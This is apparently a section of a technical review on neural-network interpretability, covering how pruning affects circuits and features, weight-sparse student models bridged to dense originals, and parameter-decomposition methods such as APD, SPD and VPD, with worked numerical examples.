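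During pruning, the number of interpretable channels stayed level until accuracy began to fall, with between 10% and 17% of the weights left. After that, the number of interpretable channels fell too. With 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable channels were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still responded to the same concept. That is a lot of continuity, given that Frankle and Bau retrained the networks from almost the beginning, but close to half of the originally interpretable channels had lost or changed their concept.

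Von Rad and Seuffert found no relationship between pruning and interpretability in GoogLeNet either. They used an automatic score that is high when the images that strongly activate a unit look alike, and its correlation with the share of weights removed was only 0.092. However, pruned networks with an accuracy of 0.1% could still score highly. A unit that responds to one colour is predictable even in a network that can't classify anything, so a high score is little evidence that anyone can understand the network's decisions.

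Two studies from 2025 do report gains in interpretability, but mostly at low or moderate sparsity. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned ResNet-18 on a ten-class image dataset. Saliency maps became more concentrated on a few pixels, especially at 10–20% pruning. They also extracted recurring visual concepts for the class "parachute". From 30% pruning, parts of the parachute increasingly shared a concept with water, folds of fabric and other unrelated textures, although accuracy stayed about the same. That part of the study relies on visual inspection of a single class.

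*When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) scored saliency maps by how much of their saliency fell inside the object's outline. Accuracy and map scores both improved at 15% sparsity in ResNet-18 and 25.8% in ResNet-50. One vision transformer, Swin, showed a partial gain at 50% sparsity, and another, ViT-B-32, showed none. In the ResNets, map scores often held steady or rose as accuracy fell, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate model.

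Neither 2025 study describes a dense model that received the same extra training as the pruned ones, so the maps may have changed because of the missing weights or because of the additional training. Von Rad and Seuffert did run this control for accuracy. Fifty more training passes brought their unpruned GoogLeNet to 72.1%, and their best pruned model reached 72.3%, so almost all of the pruned model's apparent gain could come from the extra training.

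### Comparing circuits at equal fidelity

*Sparse but Not Simpler* includes the missing control, a dense model finetuned without pruning. Its evaluation, IMPACT, compares dense and pruned models on their weights, neurons, sparse-autoencoder features, circuits and saliency maps. The main model is DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Siyu Zhang pruned it with Wanda to 70% and 90% sparsity, then gave it two passes of recovery training, either on labels or by distillation. The control received the same training on labels.

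The study also has to make circuits from different models comparable. A node is a single attention head's query, key or value, or a single dimension at one of the other five locations in each block, which gives 74,160 nodes. For each of 100 classes, a learned mask selects nodes that reproduce whether the model chooses that class, with all other nodes held at their mean and LayerNorm's rescaling limited as described earlier. The circuits still differ in how well they reproduce the model, and a circuit can look small because it does this badly.

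Zhang therefore measured fidelity with Cohen's κ,

κ = (a − e)/(1 − e),

where a is the share of images on which the circuit and the model agree, and e is the share expected by chance. Suppose a model chooses "alligator" for 10% of images. A circuit that never chooses it agrees 90% of the time, but its κ is 0. For each class, the lowest κ among the models being compared becomes the target, and every circuit loses its lowest-ranked nodes for as long as it still reaches that target. The dense model's alligator circuit, for example, shrank from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8%.

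| | Dense original | Pruned to 70%, trained on labels | Pruned to 90%, trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Average circuit, share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Average circuit, share of surviving weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The modularity gap measures how much more cleanly each MLP's weights divide into groups than randomly shuffled weights do. Pruning roughly doubled the gap at 70% sparsity and nearly quadrupled it at 90%, while finetuning alone left it at 0.27. But when the shuffles kept the zeros in place, the gap at 70% sparsity was only 0.33, so most of the added modularity is in the pattern of zeros that pruning created.

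Across both sparsities and both kinds of recovery, the pruned models' circuits were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger than the dense model's, or about 420 to 620 nodes on top of 11,100. They contained about 3 times fewer weights at 70% sparsity and 9 times fewer at 90%, but only because the whole model had fewer. The circuits of different classes were no more separate than in the dense model.

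Recovery finetuning alone enlarged the circuits by 0.24 points. Pruning to 70% added another 0.58, for a total of 0.82, compared with a total of 2.12 for magnitude pruning to 70%.

The evidence that pruning doesn't shrink circuits is stronger than the evidence that it enlarges them. When a random 10% of nodes were set to their mean activation, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-sparse models kept about half, and the 90%-sparse models kept almost none. Mean ablation may therefore force a pruned model's circuit to include extra nodes. When Zhang used activations from other images instead of means, the distilled 70%-sparse model still needed larger circuits, but the 90%-sparse one showed no clear difference. Letting LayerNorm rescale freely made the pruned models' circuits look slightly smaller, but the change wasn't statistically clear.

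The order of the training images also affects the comparison. Training the mask on all the images of one class before any others made the circuits of the distilled 90%-sparse model 6.1 points larger than the dense model's, compared with 1.46 points larger when the order was shuffled. Repeat comparisons should use the same shuffled order for every model.

### Putting the removed weights back

The sizes of the learned masks would mean little if the masks had selected arbitrary nodes. To test whether they had, Zhang pruned DeiT-III to 70% in one step, with no recovery training, so all the damage came from the missing weights. For one class at a time, Zhang then restored some of the removed weights that connect two nodes of the class's circuit in the dense model. The restored weights were about 4% of the weights in the transformer's blocks.

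Pruning had cut accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring the circuit's weights brought it back to 92%. Across all 100 classes, restoring each class's circuit weights undid 93% of the damage from Wanda and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning, measured by the log-probability of the right class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. A stricter control restored weights from outside the circuit that matched the restored circuit weights in layer and pruning score. This undid 8% of Wanda's damage, compared with 94% for the circuit's own weights.

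This is good evidence that the circuits contain what each class depends on in the original model. It is stronger than showing that a circuit works when everything else is ablated, because here the rest of the pruned network keeps running. The test covers only circuits from the dense model, so it doesn't provide the same evidence for the pruned models' circuits.

### What finetuning changes without any pruning

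Other measures in the study show why the finetuned dense control matters. One score measures how well a neuron's activation separates a class from the rest, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. It averaged 0.853 in the original model, 0.791 after pruning to 70% and training on labels, and 0.773 in the finetuned dense model. The pruned model's neurons were thus less specific than the original's but slightly more specific than the control's. In DeiT-B, an earlier version of the model, the pruned model's neurons were less specific than the control's. For 10 of 14 such comparisons in DeiT-III, finetuning alone had at least as large an effect as pruning.

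A common test of saliency maps can also mislead. It deletes pixels in order of supposed importance and scores a map higher if the model loses confidence faster. Pruned models did better on this test, but they also lost confidence faster when Zhang deleted pixels at random. The advantage of deleting pixels by importance rather than at random fell from 0.18 in the dense model to 0.14 at 70% sparsity and 0.01 at 90%. The faithfulness score that Suwal and colleagues used also rewards a rapid fall in accuracy as pixels are deleted, so the pruned models' fragility may explain part of the improvement they found.

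### Features in pruned language models

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) points out that developers often prune a language model after researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on the dense version. It would help if the dense model's features still applied after pruning. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained autoencoders on dense and pruned versions of three small models, with no recovery training after pruning, and looked for features with a close match in both. At 30% sparsity in Gemma 2 2B, 79% of features had a close match after Wanda pruning and 21% after magnitude pruning. Rarely firing features had a match much more often than frequently firing ones.

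These survival rates are hard to interpret. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random seeds matched on less than 4% of their features. The comparisons between dense and pruned models used one reference seed, so both autoencoders probably started from the same random weights. That would raise the match rate. Rare features also receive fewer training updates and may stay closer to that shared starting point.

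Borobia and colleagues also applied an existing autoencoder for the dense Gemma 3 1B to a copy of the model with half its weights pruned by Wanda. The share of variance it failed to reconstruct rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%, and they conclude that such autoencoders remain usable after pruning. But pruning had raised the model's perplexity from 64 to about 34,000. Reconstruction can evidently stay good even when the model no longer works, so it can't show that the features keep their old roles.

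### Why models trained to be sparse can differ

The results on pruning are compatible with the 16-fold smaller circuits that Gao and colleagues found in models trained with sparse weights. A model that is sparse throughout training has to organise its computation around few connections. Magnitude pruning and Wanda remove weights from a computation that dense training has already organised, and neither rule rewards keeping the classes apart. The original neurons also remain, with whatever mixture of concepts they had. *Sparse but Not Simpler* offers this explanation as a hypothesis, and training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch would test it.

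Frankle and Bau's lottery ticket networks come close to such a test, because they trained with most of their weights missing almost from the start. Their units were no easier to interpret. But Frankle and Bau counted interpretable units rather than circuits, and took the mask from a dense network, so the two results are compatible.

### Large weights that do nothing

Pruning might work better if the model is first described in terms of interpretable units. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tried this on a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP neurons with 4,096 more interpretable features and calculated the direct effect of every token, position and feature on the others and on the output. This gives 331 million "virtual weights", each a product of the model's matrices.

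Many of these virtual weights are large but useless. The largest one from the token "IN" goes to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Useful connections create unwanted ones because they all share a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

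They measure a weight's helpfulness by how much the loss rises when they remove it. This takes too much compute to do for every weight, so they also estimate its effectiveness, meaning how much its removal changes the output probabilities in either direction. For a weight w that leads straight to an output token, effectiveness is

½ · w² · average of s²·p(1 − p),

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability of the output token. Without the factor p(1 − p), this would give the same ranking as Wanda's score. The extra factor is close to zero when the token is never plausible. If s is 1, a weight of 3 towards a token with probability 0.0001 scores about 0.00045, while a weight of 1 towards a token with probability 0.3 scores 0.105.

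Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the cross-entropy by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Removing the smallest weights first did much worse. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range.

Filtering by effectiveness makes the list of connections from a single token or feature easier to read. For example, the top continuations for "IN" become plausible upper-case endings. Filtering doesn't make the whole model readable, because the remaining 30% is still about 99 million virtual weights, 34 times the original model's parameter count. It also can't produce a smaller model to run, since deleting one virtual weight doesn't correspond to any edit of the original matrices.

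Nearly half of a random sample of virtual weights had positive average helpfulness, so Turner and colleagues doubt that ranking the weights better would produce a much sparser model. They expect more progress from describing the model in different units.

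## Training a weight-sparse student beside the original

Removing weights from a trained model leaves its neurons much as they were, and the circuits don't get smaller. Gao and colleagues instead train a new model while holding nearly all of its weights at zero. The new model is easier to understand, but if it is trained alone, it is weak evidence about how any other model works. To study an existing dense model, they train the sparse model beside it as a student, with translators that convert each model's activations into the other's.

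### Keeping most weights at zero

Most of Gao and colleagues' models resemble GPT-2, with 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels (the individual numbers that make up the stream). They learn to predict Python code. Each training step works roughly like this:

1. Update every weight in the usual way.
2. In each matrix, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries. To stop neurons from going permanently silent, the procedure avoids leaving any of them with fewer than four nonzero weights.
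3. Lower the fraction for the next step. It starts at 100% and falls steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

A weight at zero still receives a gradient, so it can become nonzero again if a single update makes it larger in magnitude than one of the weights that were kept. Gao and colleagues found that gradually lowering the fraction of nonzero weights helped a great deal, though they think the method could explore different patterns of zeros more efficiently.

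The models are sparse in their activations as well as their weights, keeping only the largest quarter of the activations at each node location. One part stays dense, a table that scores every possible next token from the current token alone. With this table, the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow each other.

Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed width gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shrinks the circuits and improves the predictions, perhaps because each neuron then has fewer connections and the connections can be arranged in more ways.

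### Circuits small enough to draw

To measure how readable the models are, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a short piece of Python has two possible continuations. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quote that opened it. In others, it must close a list with one bracket or two, or work out whether a variable holds a set or a string. They pruned each model with the learned node masks, then took the geometric mean of the number of edges across tasks. The 16-fold gap mentioned earlier compares this mean for a sparse and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss.

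Part of that gap follows from the definition of an edge. If a circuit keeps ten neurons and the ten channels they read from, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model in which each neuron reads from four channels has at most 40. A 16-fold drop in edges therefore doesn't mean a 16-fold drop in neurons, though the edge count is still a fair measure of how much a person has to read.

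The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes it in four steps:

1. The token that opens the string activates one of two residual channels, one for double quotes and one for single quotes. Call their values a and b.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP turn these into a "quote detector", which is positive for either kind of quote, and a "quote type" signal, which is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. In simplified form, these are a + b and a − b.
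3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote and ignores the text in between.
4. The head copies the type signal to the last token, where it raises the score of the matching closing quote.

Suppose the query times the key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at each of ten other tokens. The quote then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 10), or 94%, of the head's attention. If the type signal is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the head delivers +0.94 or −0.94 to the last token.

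The two neurons, the key and query channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to this circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about the circuit for counting brackets, whose six main channels have 283 edges. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Drori's tests in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* also suggest that a readable pruned circuit can misdescribe even the sparse model it came from.

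### What separately trained models have in common

The bracket circuit finds the nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, which predicts that the model will close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The dense models may therefore also use an average, although they could fail on long lists for another reason.

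Sparse and dense models also predict much the same tokens poorly. Their losses on individual tokens correlate about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random seeds. This result concerns only outputs, and the evidence about internal connections is less encouraging.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse versions of a 416-million-parameter transformer to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They grouped each circuit's connections by layer, type of component and role, then compared the ten highest-scoring groups in each model. The overlap between the dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline. At other sparsity levels, the overlap was somewhat above chance.

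The same two models shared few attention heads, with an overlap of 0.028 when ties between heads' scores were broken at random. The procedure originally reported an overlap of 0.666 because many heads had tied scores and it took them in numerical order, which picked the same ones in both models. In the example that Sheng and Fu drew in detail, both models followed the same rough route from input to output through different components. A sparse model trained alone can therefore suggest what to look for in a dense one, but it can't replace an analysis of the dense model itself.

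### Tying the student to the original

Gao and colleagues call their translators bridges and place one before each attention layer and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the original's activations into the student's, and a decoder, which does the reverse. The encoder is a matrix followed by a step that keeps only the largest values, and the decoder is just a matrix. A bridge is thus a kind of sparse autoencoder, except that its features are the student's residual channels, so the student's weights show how later features depend on earlier ones.

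Let dᵢ and sᵢ be the original's and the student's activations before sublayer i, fᵢ the encoder and gᵢ the decoder. Let p be the original's output distribution. Dᵢ and Sᵢ stand for the rest of the original and the rest of the student, from sublayer i to the output. Training minimises a combination of four losses:

| Loss | Formula | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | the student's cross-entropy on the next token | The student predicts text by itself |
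| Activation matching | Σᵢ [NMSE(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)] | Each bridge translates accurately in both directions |
| Dense to sparse | Σᵢ KL(p, Sᵢ(fᵢ(dᵢ))) | The student can take over from the original |
| Sparse to dense | Σᵢ KL(p, Dᵢ(gᵢ(sᵢ))) | The original can take over from the student |

NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target. The last two losses come from hybrid forward passes. A four-layer model has eight sublayers. If the switch comes before the fifth, the original runs the first four, the encoder translates the result, and the student runs the last four. The hybrid should give nearly the same probabilities as the original. The sparse-to-dense loss uses the same setup with the two models swapped.

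The hybrid passes are useful because a small error in the activations can affect the output a lot if it falls in a direction that later layers rely on. Activation matching penalises errors only by their size, while the KL losses penalise them by their effect on the output. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense sublayers, but a four-layer model has 2⁸ = 256 of them, so the losses cover only those that switch once between sparse and dense.

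This is much stricter than ordinary distillation, which compares only the final outputs. If the matching and KL losses were close to zero, each sublayer of the student would do roughly the same step as the corresponding sublayer of the original, at least on the training text. A student that did the steps in a different order would have a high loss.

Bridges don't constrain what happens inside a sublayer. In the earlier toy example, the original network and its two-neuron student would have identical inputs and outputs at the bridges on either side of the MLP as long as x and y are not negative, even though the student has no neuron that computes x + y. The exact edges of a bridged student's circuit are therefore weaker evidence about the original than the signals that pass between the student's sublayers.

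The pretraining loss can also make the student diverge from the original, because it rewards predicting the correct next token even where the original predicts the wrong one. But if this loss has too little weight, the student might work only in combination with the original.

### Steering the original through a bridge

Gao and colleagues tested the idea by finding a signal in the student and changing the corresponding signal in the original. They first prune the student on one task, then choose a channel by hand that is important to the circuit and seems to represent something recognisable. They record the channel's activation at each token t on the actual prompt, aₜ, and on a counterfactual prompt, a′ₜ. The change they make to the original's activations at that token is

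α · r · (a′ₜ − aₜ) · gⱼ,

where gⱼ is the direction in the original that the decoder assigns to channel j, r corrects for the different scales of the two residual streams, and α is a steering strength from 0 to 1. If the channel is 2 at the opening quote of the actual prompt and −2 at that of the counterfactual one, a strength of 0.5 adds −2·r·gⱼ at that token.

The first experiment used the task of closing quotes, and the original and the student each had four layers. The student's circuit resembled the 12-node one, and the chosen channel carried the quote type into the last attention layer. Gao and colleagues gave the original a string that opened with a double quote, then steered the channel towards its value for a single quote. The original's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply.

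In the second experiment, a line ending in "while True" needs a colon next, and one ending in "return True" needs a new line. A second student, bridged to the same original, had a channel that was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", all of which end in a colon. Gao and colleagues gave the original a "return True" line and steered this channel towards its value for "while True". The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than the probability of a single quote had in the first experiment. They say this is consistent with having only partly edited the original's representation of how the line should end.

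The weaker effect has several possible causes. The original may spread this information over several directions, of which the channel captures one. The bridge may translate the channel imperfectly. The change also came just before the last MLP, so it did not affect any information that earlier layers had already passed on. Steering several channels together, or steering the same signal at an earlier sublayer, would help distinguish these causes.

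### What the steering results establish

In the experiments, moving the original model's activations along the direction gⱼ changes its predictions in the way the student's circuit suggests. This causal effect is better evidence than a correlation between the two models' activations, and the retraining methods described earlier lack this kind of test.

However, the sparse-to-dense loss trains the decoder to produce activations that the original model can use. If a bridge works, replacing the student's whole activation vector for a double quote with the one for a single quote should change the original model's answer. The experiment's contribution is to show that a single channel carries enough of the difference to change the answer, and that a person could find that channel by reading a small circuit.

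Steering doesn't show how the original computes the quote type, or whether it finds the opening quote the way the student does. Steering the student's quote detector instead of its quote type would test this. If the original uses the same mechanism, turning down the detector should make the original's attention heads attend less to the opening quote. Deleting the quote-type direction from the original would test whether that direction is necessary, since the original might have other copies of the same information.

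Subtracting the original's average activations on single-quoted strings from its average activations on double-quoted ones might give an equally good direction without a student. If that direction steers just as well, the student's advantage would have to come from helping to explain how the signal arises and what uses it. Another test would compare two students bridged to the same original from different random seeds. Their circuits for the same task should be similar if they reflect the original, but may differ if training merely found one of many sparse solutions.

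Both experiments used small models trained on Python code. Gao and colleagues still called the results on dense models preliminary when they presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

### The cost of a sparse student

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply whole blocks of numbers. On an H100, these units can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks, so a sparse model either wastes the fast units on zeros or uses the slow ones. Training has the further problem that the gradients and optimiser state stay dense even when the weights are sparse.

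Gao and colleagues expect better software to help but think that models with scattered zeros will never match the efficiency of dense ones. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still listed both problems as open in November 2026. A full sparse copy of a frontier model is therefore not feasible with this method.

One of their proposals is to bridge a student on a narrow but important range of text, such as cases where a model refuses a request or might deceive its user. The student would need to explain much less, and they suggest that it could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. But narrow data makes it easier for a student to imitate the original with a different rule, as some of the pronoun circuits in Drori's experiments did. A narrow student would need tests on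 prompts where the plausible rules predict different outputs, and its match with the original would be little evidence that the two also match on text outside its training range.

Gao and colleagues' larger goal, which doesn't depend on bridges, is to eventually train a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, then look for its mechanisms in frontier models. Bridging such a model to a dense one could also show how dense models pack many features into few neurons.

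Yan and colleagues approximate each of the original's matrices as the product of two sparse ones, instead of training a student. They did this for all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2, then fine-tuned only the nonzero entries, reaching a cross-entropy of 3.44 after 20.6 million tokens. A weight-sparse model they trained from scratch, with the same 26.8 million nonzero weights, reached 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens, about 140 times as many. However, the comparison was at about 68% sparsity, far below the 99.9% of Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

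Few people seem to have trained another bridged student. One exception is *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*, a two-layer sparse model released on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with 1 in 64 weights nonzero. It was trained on 3 billion tokens with Gao and colleagues' procedure, which bridged it to a dense model of simple stories. No one appears to have published an analysis of its circuits, or a study that extends weight-sparse bridges to a larger language model.

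### Describing single weights

If sparse training really separates a model's computations, it might be possible to say what a single weight is for. Researchers tested this in 2026 on Gao and colleagues' sparse model of Python, sparse and dense models of simple stories from Drori, and Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense language model. For each weight they sampled, the procedure was:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
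2. Show these to a large language model, which proposes about 100 short rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a few lines of Python that check the current token and its neighbours.
3. Put the weight back only where the rule applies, then only where it doesn't. A good rule recovers at least 75% of the lost performance in the first case and at most 25% in the second. It may apply to no more than half of all tokens.
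4. Check the best rule on new text.

For example, removing one weight from the Python model raised the cross-entropy by 0.00042. Restoring the weight only at the words "import" and "from" removed the entire increase, while restoring it everywhere else removed none of it.

Between 12% and 31% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had a description that passed. In the dense models, a few per cent passed on a single sample of new text, but almost none passed when the researchers required reliable scores across ten samples. About 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted from sample to sample in the sparse models, compared with 47% in Pythia-70M.

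The ranking of the models is more reliable than their pass rates. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rate by up to 30 percentage points, but the sparse models always came out ahead. The results also depend on which rules are permitted. One weight in the quote-closing circuit matters inside open strings, and rules about the current token alone could not describe it. The best of them scored −0.98, where 1 is perfect. Allowing rules to look back eight tokens raised the score to 0.83.

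A rule of this kind describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. Dense models are also at a disadvantage because most of their individual weights have tiny effects, which makes any description hard to verify. The result is a reason to want a weight-sparse student, but it doesn't show that the student's weights describe the original, because the sparse models in the test had no bridges to a dense one.

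### A testbed with known neurons

Checking whether a student has recovered the original's structure is hard because nobody knows what that structure is. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a language model that makes such checks easier. It has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active can fire on any token.

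This is activation sparsity, and the weights are dense. As *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains, zero weights guarantee that the interactions between neurons are sparse and free of interference. The testbed doesn't have that guarantee, but its neurons are much easier to describe than usual. A language model wrote a description of each neuron and used it to predict which new passages would activate the neuron. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 60% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons retained at least 95% of the predicted token's probability.

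Korznikov and colleagues then trained a sparse student to imitate one of the model's MLPs. The student had the same number of neurons and the same limit of 8 active neurons, so in principle it could have copied the MLP exactly. Its outputs had an error of about 1%. But when the researchers matched each true neuron's output vector with the most similar one in the student, the average cosine similarity was only 0.709, where 1 means the same direction. So a student can imitate a layer closely but recover its neurons only approximately, even when the original layer is already sparse.

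They also ran the conversion backwards by distilling the same MLP into a dense one with 1,024 neurons. About 80% of each sparse neuron's influence went to roughly 20 dense neurons, while each dense neuron received 80% of its influence from roughly 150 sparse ones. The dense neurons' weights partly resembled weighted averages of the corresponding sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled matches. This dense layer contains a compressed version of a larger sparse one, as the superposition hypothesis predicts, but only because the researchers trained it to imitate one.

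The compressed layer would make a good test for sparse students. A researcher could train a student on the dense layer alone, then compare its neurons with the 8,192 that the dense layer was trained to imitate. Testing bridges this way would require a whole dense model distilled from a weight-sparse one, so that the correct connections were known as well as the correct neurons.

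## Rewriting the weights as a sum of simple parts

A sparse student has its own weights, so even a close match leaves some doubt about what the original model does. Parameter decomposition instead splits the original model's weights into parts that sum to those weights, and looks for a split in which the model needs only a few parts on any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may be spread over many neurons and several layers, but together they form one part. Removing that part should affect only the inputs on which the model uses the fact.

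### Splitting a two-by-two matrix

Suppose a layer's weight matrix W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its inputs (x, y) are always multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1). W is the sum of two parts, P and Q:

| | Rows | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | (3, 3) | (1, −1) |
| P | (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Q | (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |

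Each part is a rank-one matrix, so it computes a single number from the input and outputs a fixed vector scaled by that number. The number is x + y for P and x − y for Q. The layer needs only P on the first kind of input and only Q on the second.

Splitting W into its two columns also gives two rank-one parts that sum to W, but the layer would then need both parts for both kinds of input. If the inputs were always multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1), splitting by column would be better. The best split therefore depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

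A split can also cheat. These three parts add up to W too:

| | Rows | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | (3, 0) and (3, 0) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| D | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| E | (−2, 1) and (−1, 2) | (−1, 1) | (−3, −3) |

C alone gives the right output on (1, 1), and D alone does so on (1, −1). E is the difference between W and C + D. This split only encodes one answer per input, so we learn nothing from it about how W works. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the same construction for a whole dataset, with one invented part per training example and a leftover part to correct the sum.

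Partial ablation reveals the problem with C and D. With C on and D at half strength, the output on (1, 1) changes from (3, 3) to (3.5, 2.5). Changing Q's strength doesn't affect the output on (1, 1), and changing P's strength doesn't affect the output on the other input. P and Q are the only pair of parts that passes this test on these inputs.

### Three versions of the method

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues published in January 2025, set three requirements. The parts must sum to the original weights, the model should need as few of them as possible on each input, and each should be simple, meaning that it involves few layers and has low rank. Braun and colleagues call the first requirement "faithfulness", but it concerns only the weights. In APD, every part is a full set of weights for the whole network. A training step works like this:

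1. Run the original and use gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output.
2. Add up only the k parts with the highest scores and run the network with that sum as its weights.
3. Adjust the parts to reduce three losses: the gap between the sum of all the parts and the original weights, the gap between the k-part network's output and the original's, and a penalty that pushes the active parts towards low rank.

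*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) identifies three problems with APD. Storing a hundred parts takes a hundred times the model's memory, the results depend heavily on guessing the right k, and gradients often estimate the effects of ablation poorly.

Their method, SPD, uses rank-one parts that each belong to a single matrix. There can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns, so SPD can separate computations in superposition. In place of gradients and a fixed k, a small trained network predicts each part's causal importance g on each input, from 0 (the model doesn't need it) to 1 (it does). The part then runs at strength

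m = g + (1 − g)·r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 is always fully on, while one with g = 0 can have any strength. Training makes the network's output match the original's at these random strengths and penalises large values of g.

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the 2026 method that Bushnaq and colleagues used on a language model, fixes two faults that appeared when they scaled SPD up. First, testing with random strengths covers typical ablations but can miss the worst ones. Suppose 1,000 unneeded parts each shift an output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Random strengths typically leave an error of about 0.09, but an adversary that keeps only the upward half creates an error of 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions without an adversary, some choices of strengths made the output worse than random guessing. VPD therefore also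 trains against strengths chosen by gradient ascent to do the most damage.

To stop the adversary from exploiting harmless noise like this, VPD carries the adversary's strengths over from one training batch to the next and updates them only three times per batch. In evaluation, the adversary must use the same strengths for every text in a batch. This directs it toward flaws that affect many inputs.

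The second fault is that one rank-one part can do two unrelated jobs if the model never needs both at once. Splitting the part in two would not reduce SPD's penalty. VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which the model needs a part. If the model needs a part on 1,000 tokens, the penalty is 1,000·log₂(1,001), or about 9,970. Splitting it into two parts that the model needs on 500 tokens each lowers the total to about 8,970.

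VPD also treats the difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts as one more part, which makes the sum exact. Training requires the model to work without this extra part, which discourages leaving anything important in it.

### Toy models with known answers

The first test was the small network from Elhage and colleagues that stores five features in two dimensions. Each column of its weight matrix matters only when its corresponding feature is present, so the correct decomposition has five parts, one per column. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, can find at most two. APD found all five, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true columns, but they were about 11% too small. SPD's parts matched the columns' directions to three decimal places and were less than 1% too small.

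Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix, which copies its input unchanged, into the middle of the network. APD failed on this network. SPD used five parts for the features and two for the identity matrix, though it could use up to 20 for each matrix. The model needs both identity parts on almost every input, so many other pairs with the same sum would work equally well, and the two parts can only be interpreted together.

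A third network computes x + ReLU(x) for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. Both methods split its input weights into 100 parts, one per function. Braun and colleagues checked APD's parts by ablating half of them at a time. The output barely changed when the parts for the active inputs were kept, but the error rose sharply when they were ablated. Some parts also contributed slightly to a second function.

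The two methods gave different results for the same network's output weights. APD found about 100 parts, while SPD found 50 rank-one parts that act together as a single block. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and that APD's result came from a badly chosen k. But they were unsure of the correct answer beforehand, so this result is weaker evidence than the other toy results.

### Decomposing a small language model

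VPD split 24 matrices of the four-layer language model from the earlier pruning tests into as many as 38,912 parts. Roughly 10,000 of these were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them on each token. The last column below gives the share of the original model's training compute that would have been enough to reach each loss.

| What runs | Cross-entropy | Equivalent training compute |
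|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
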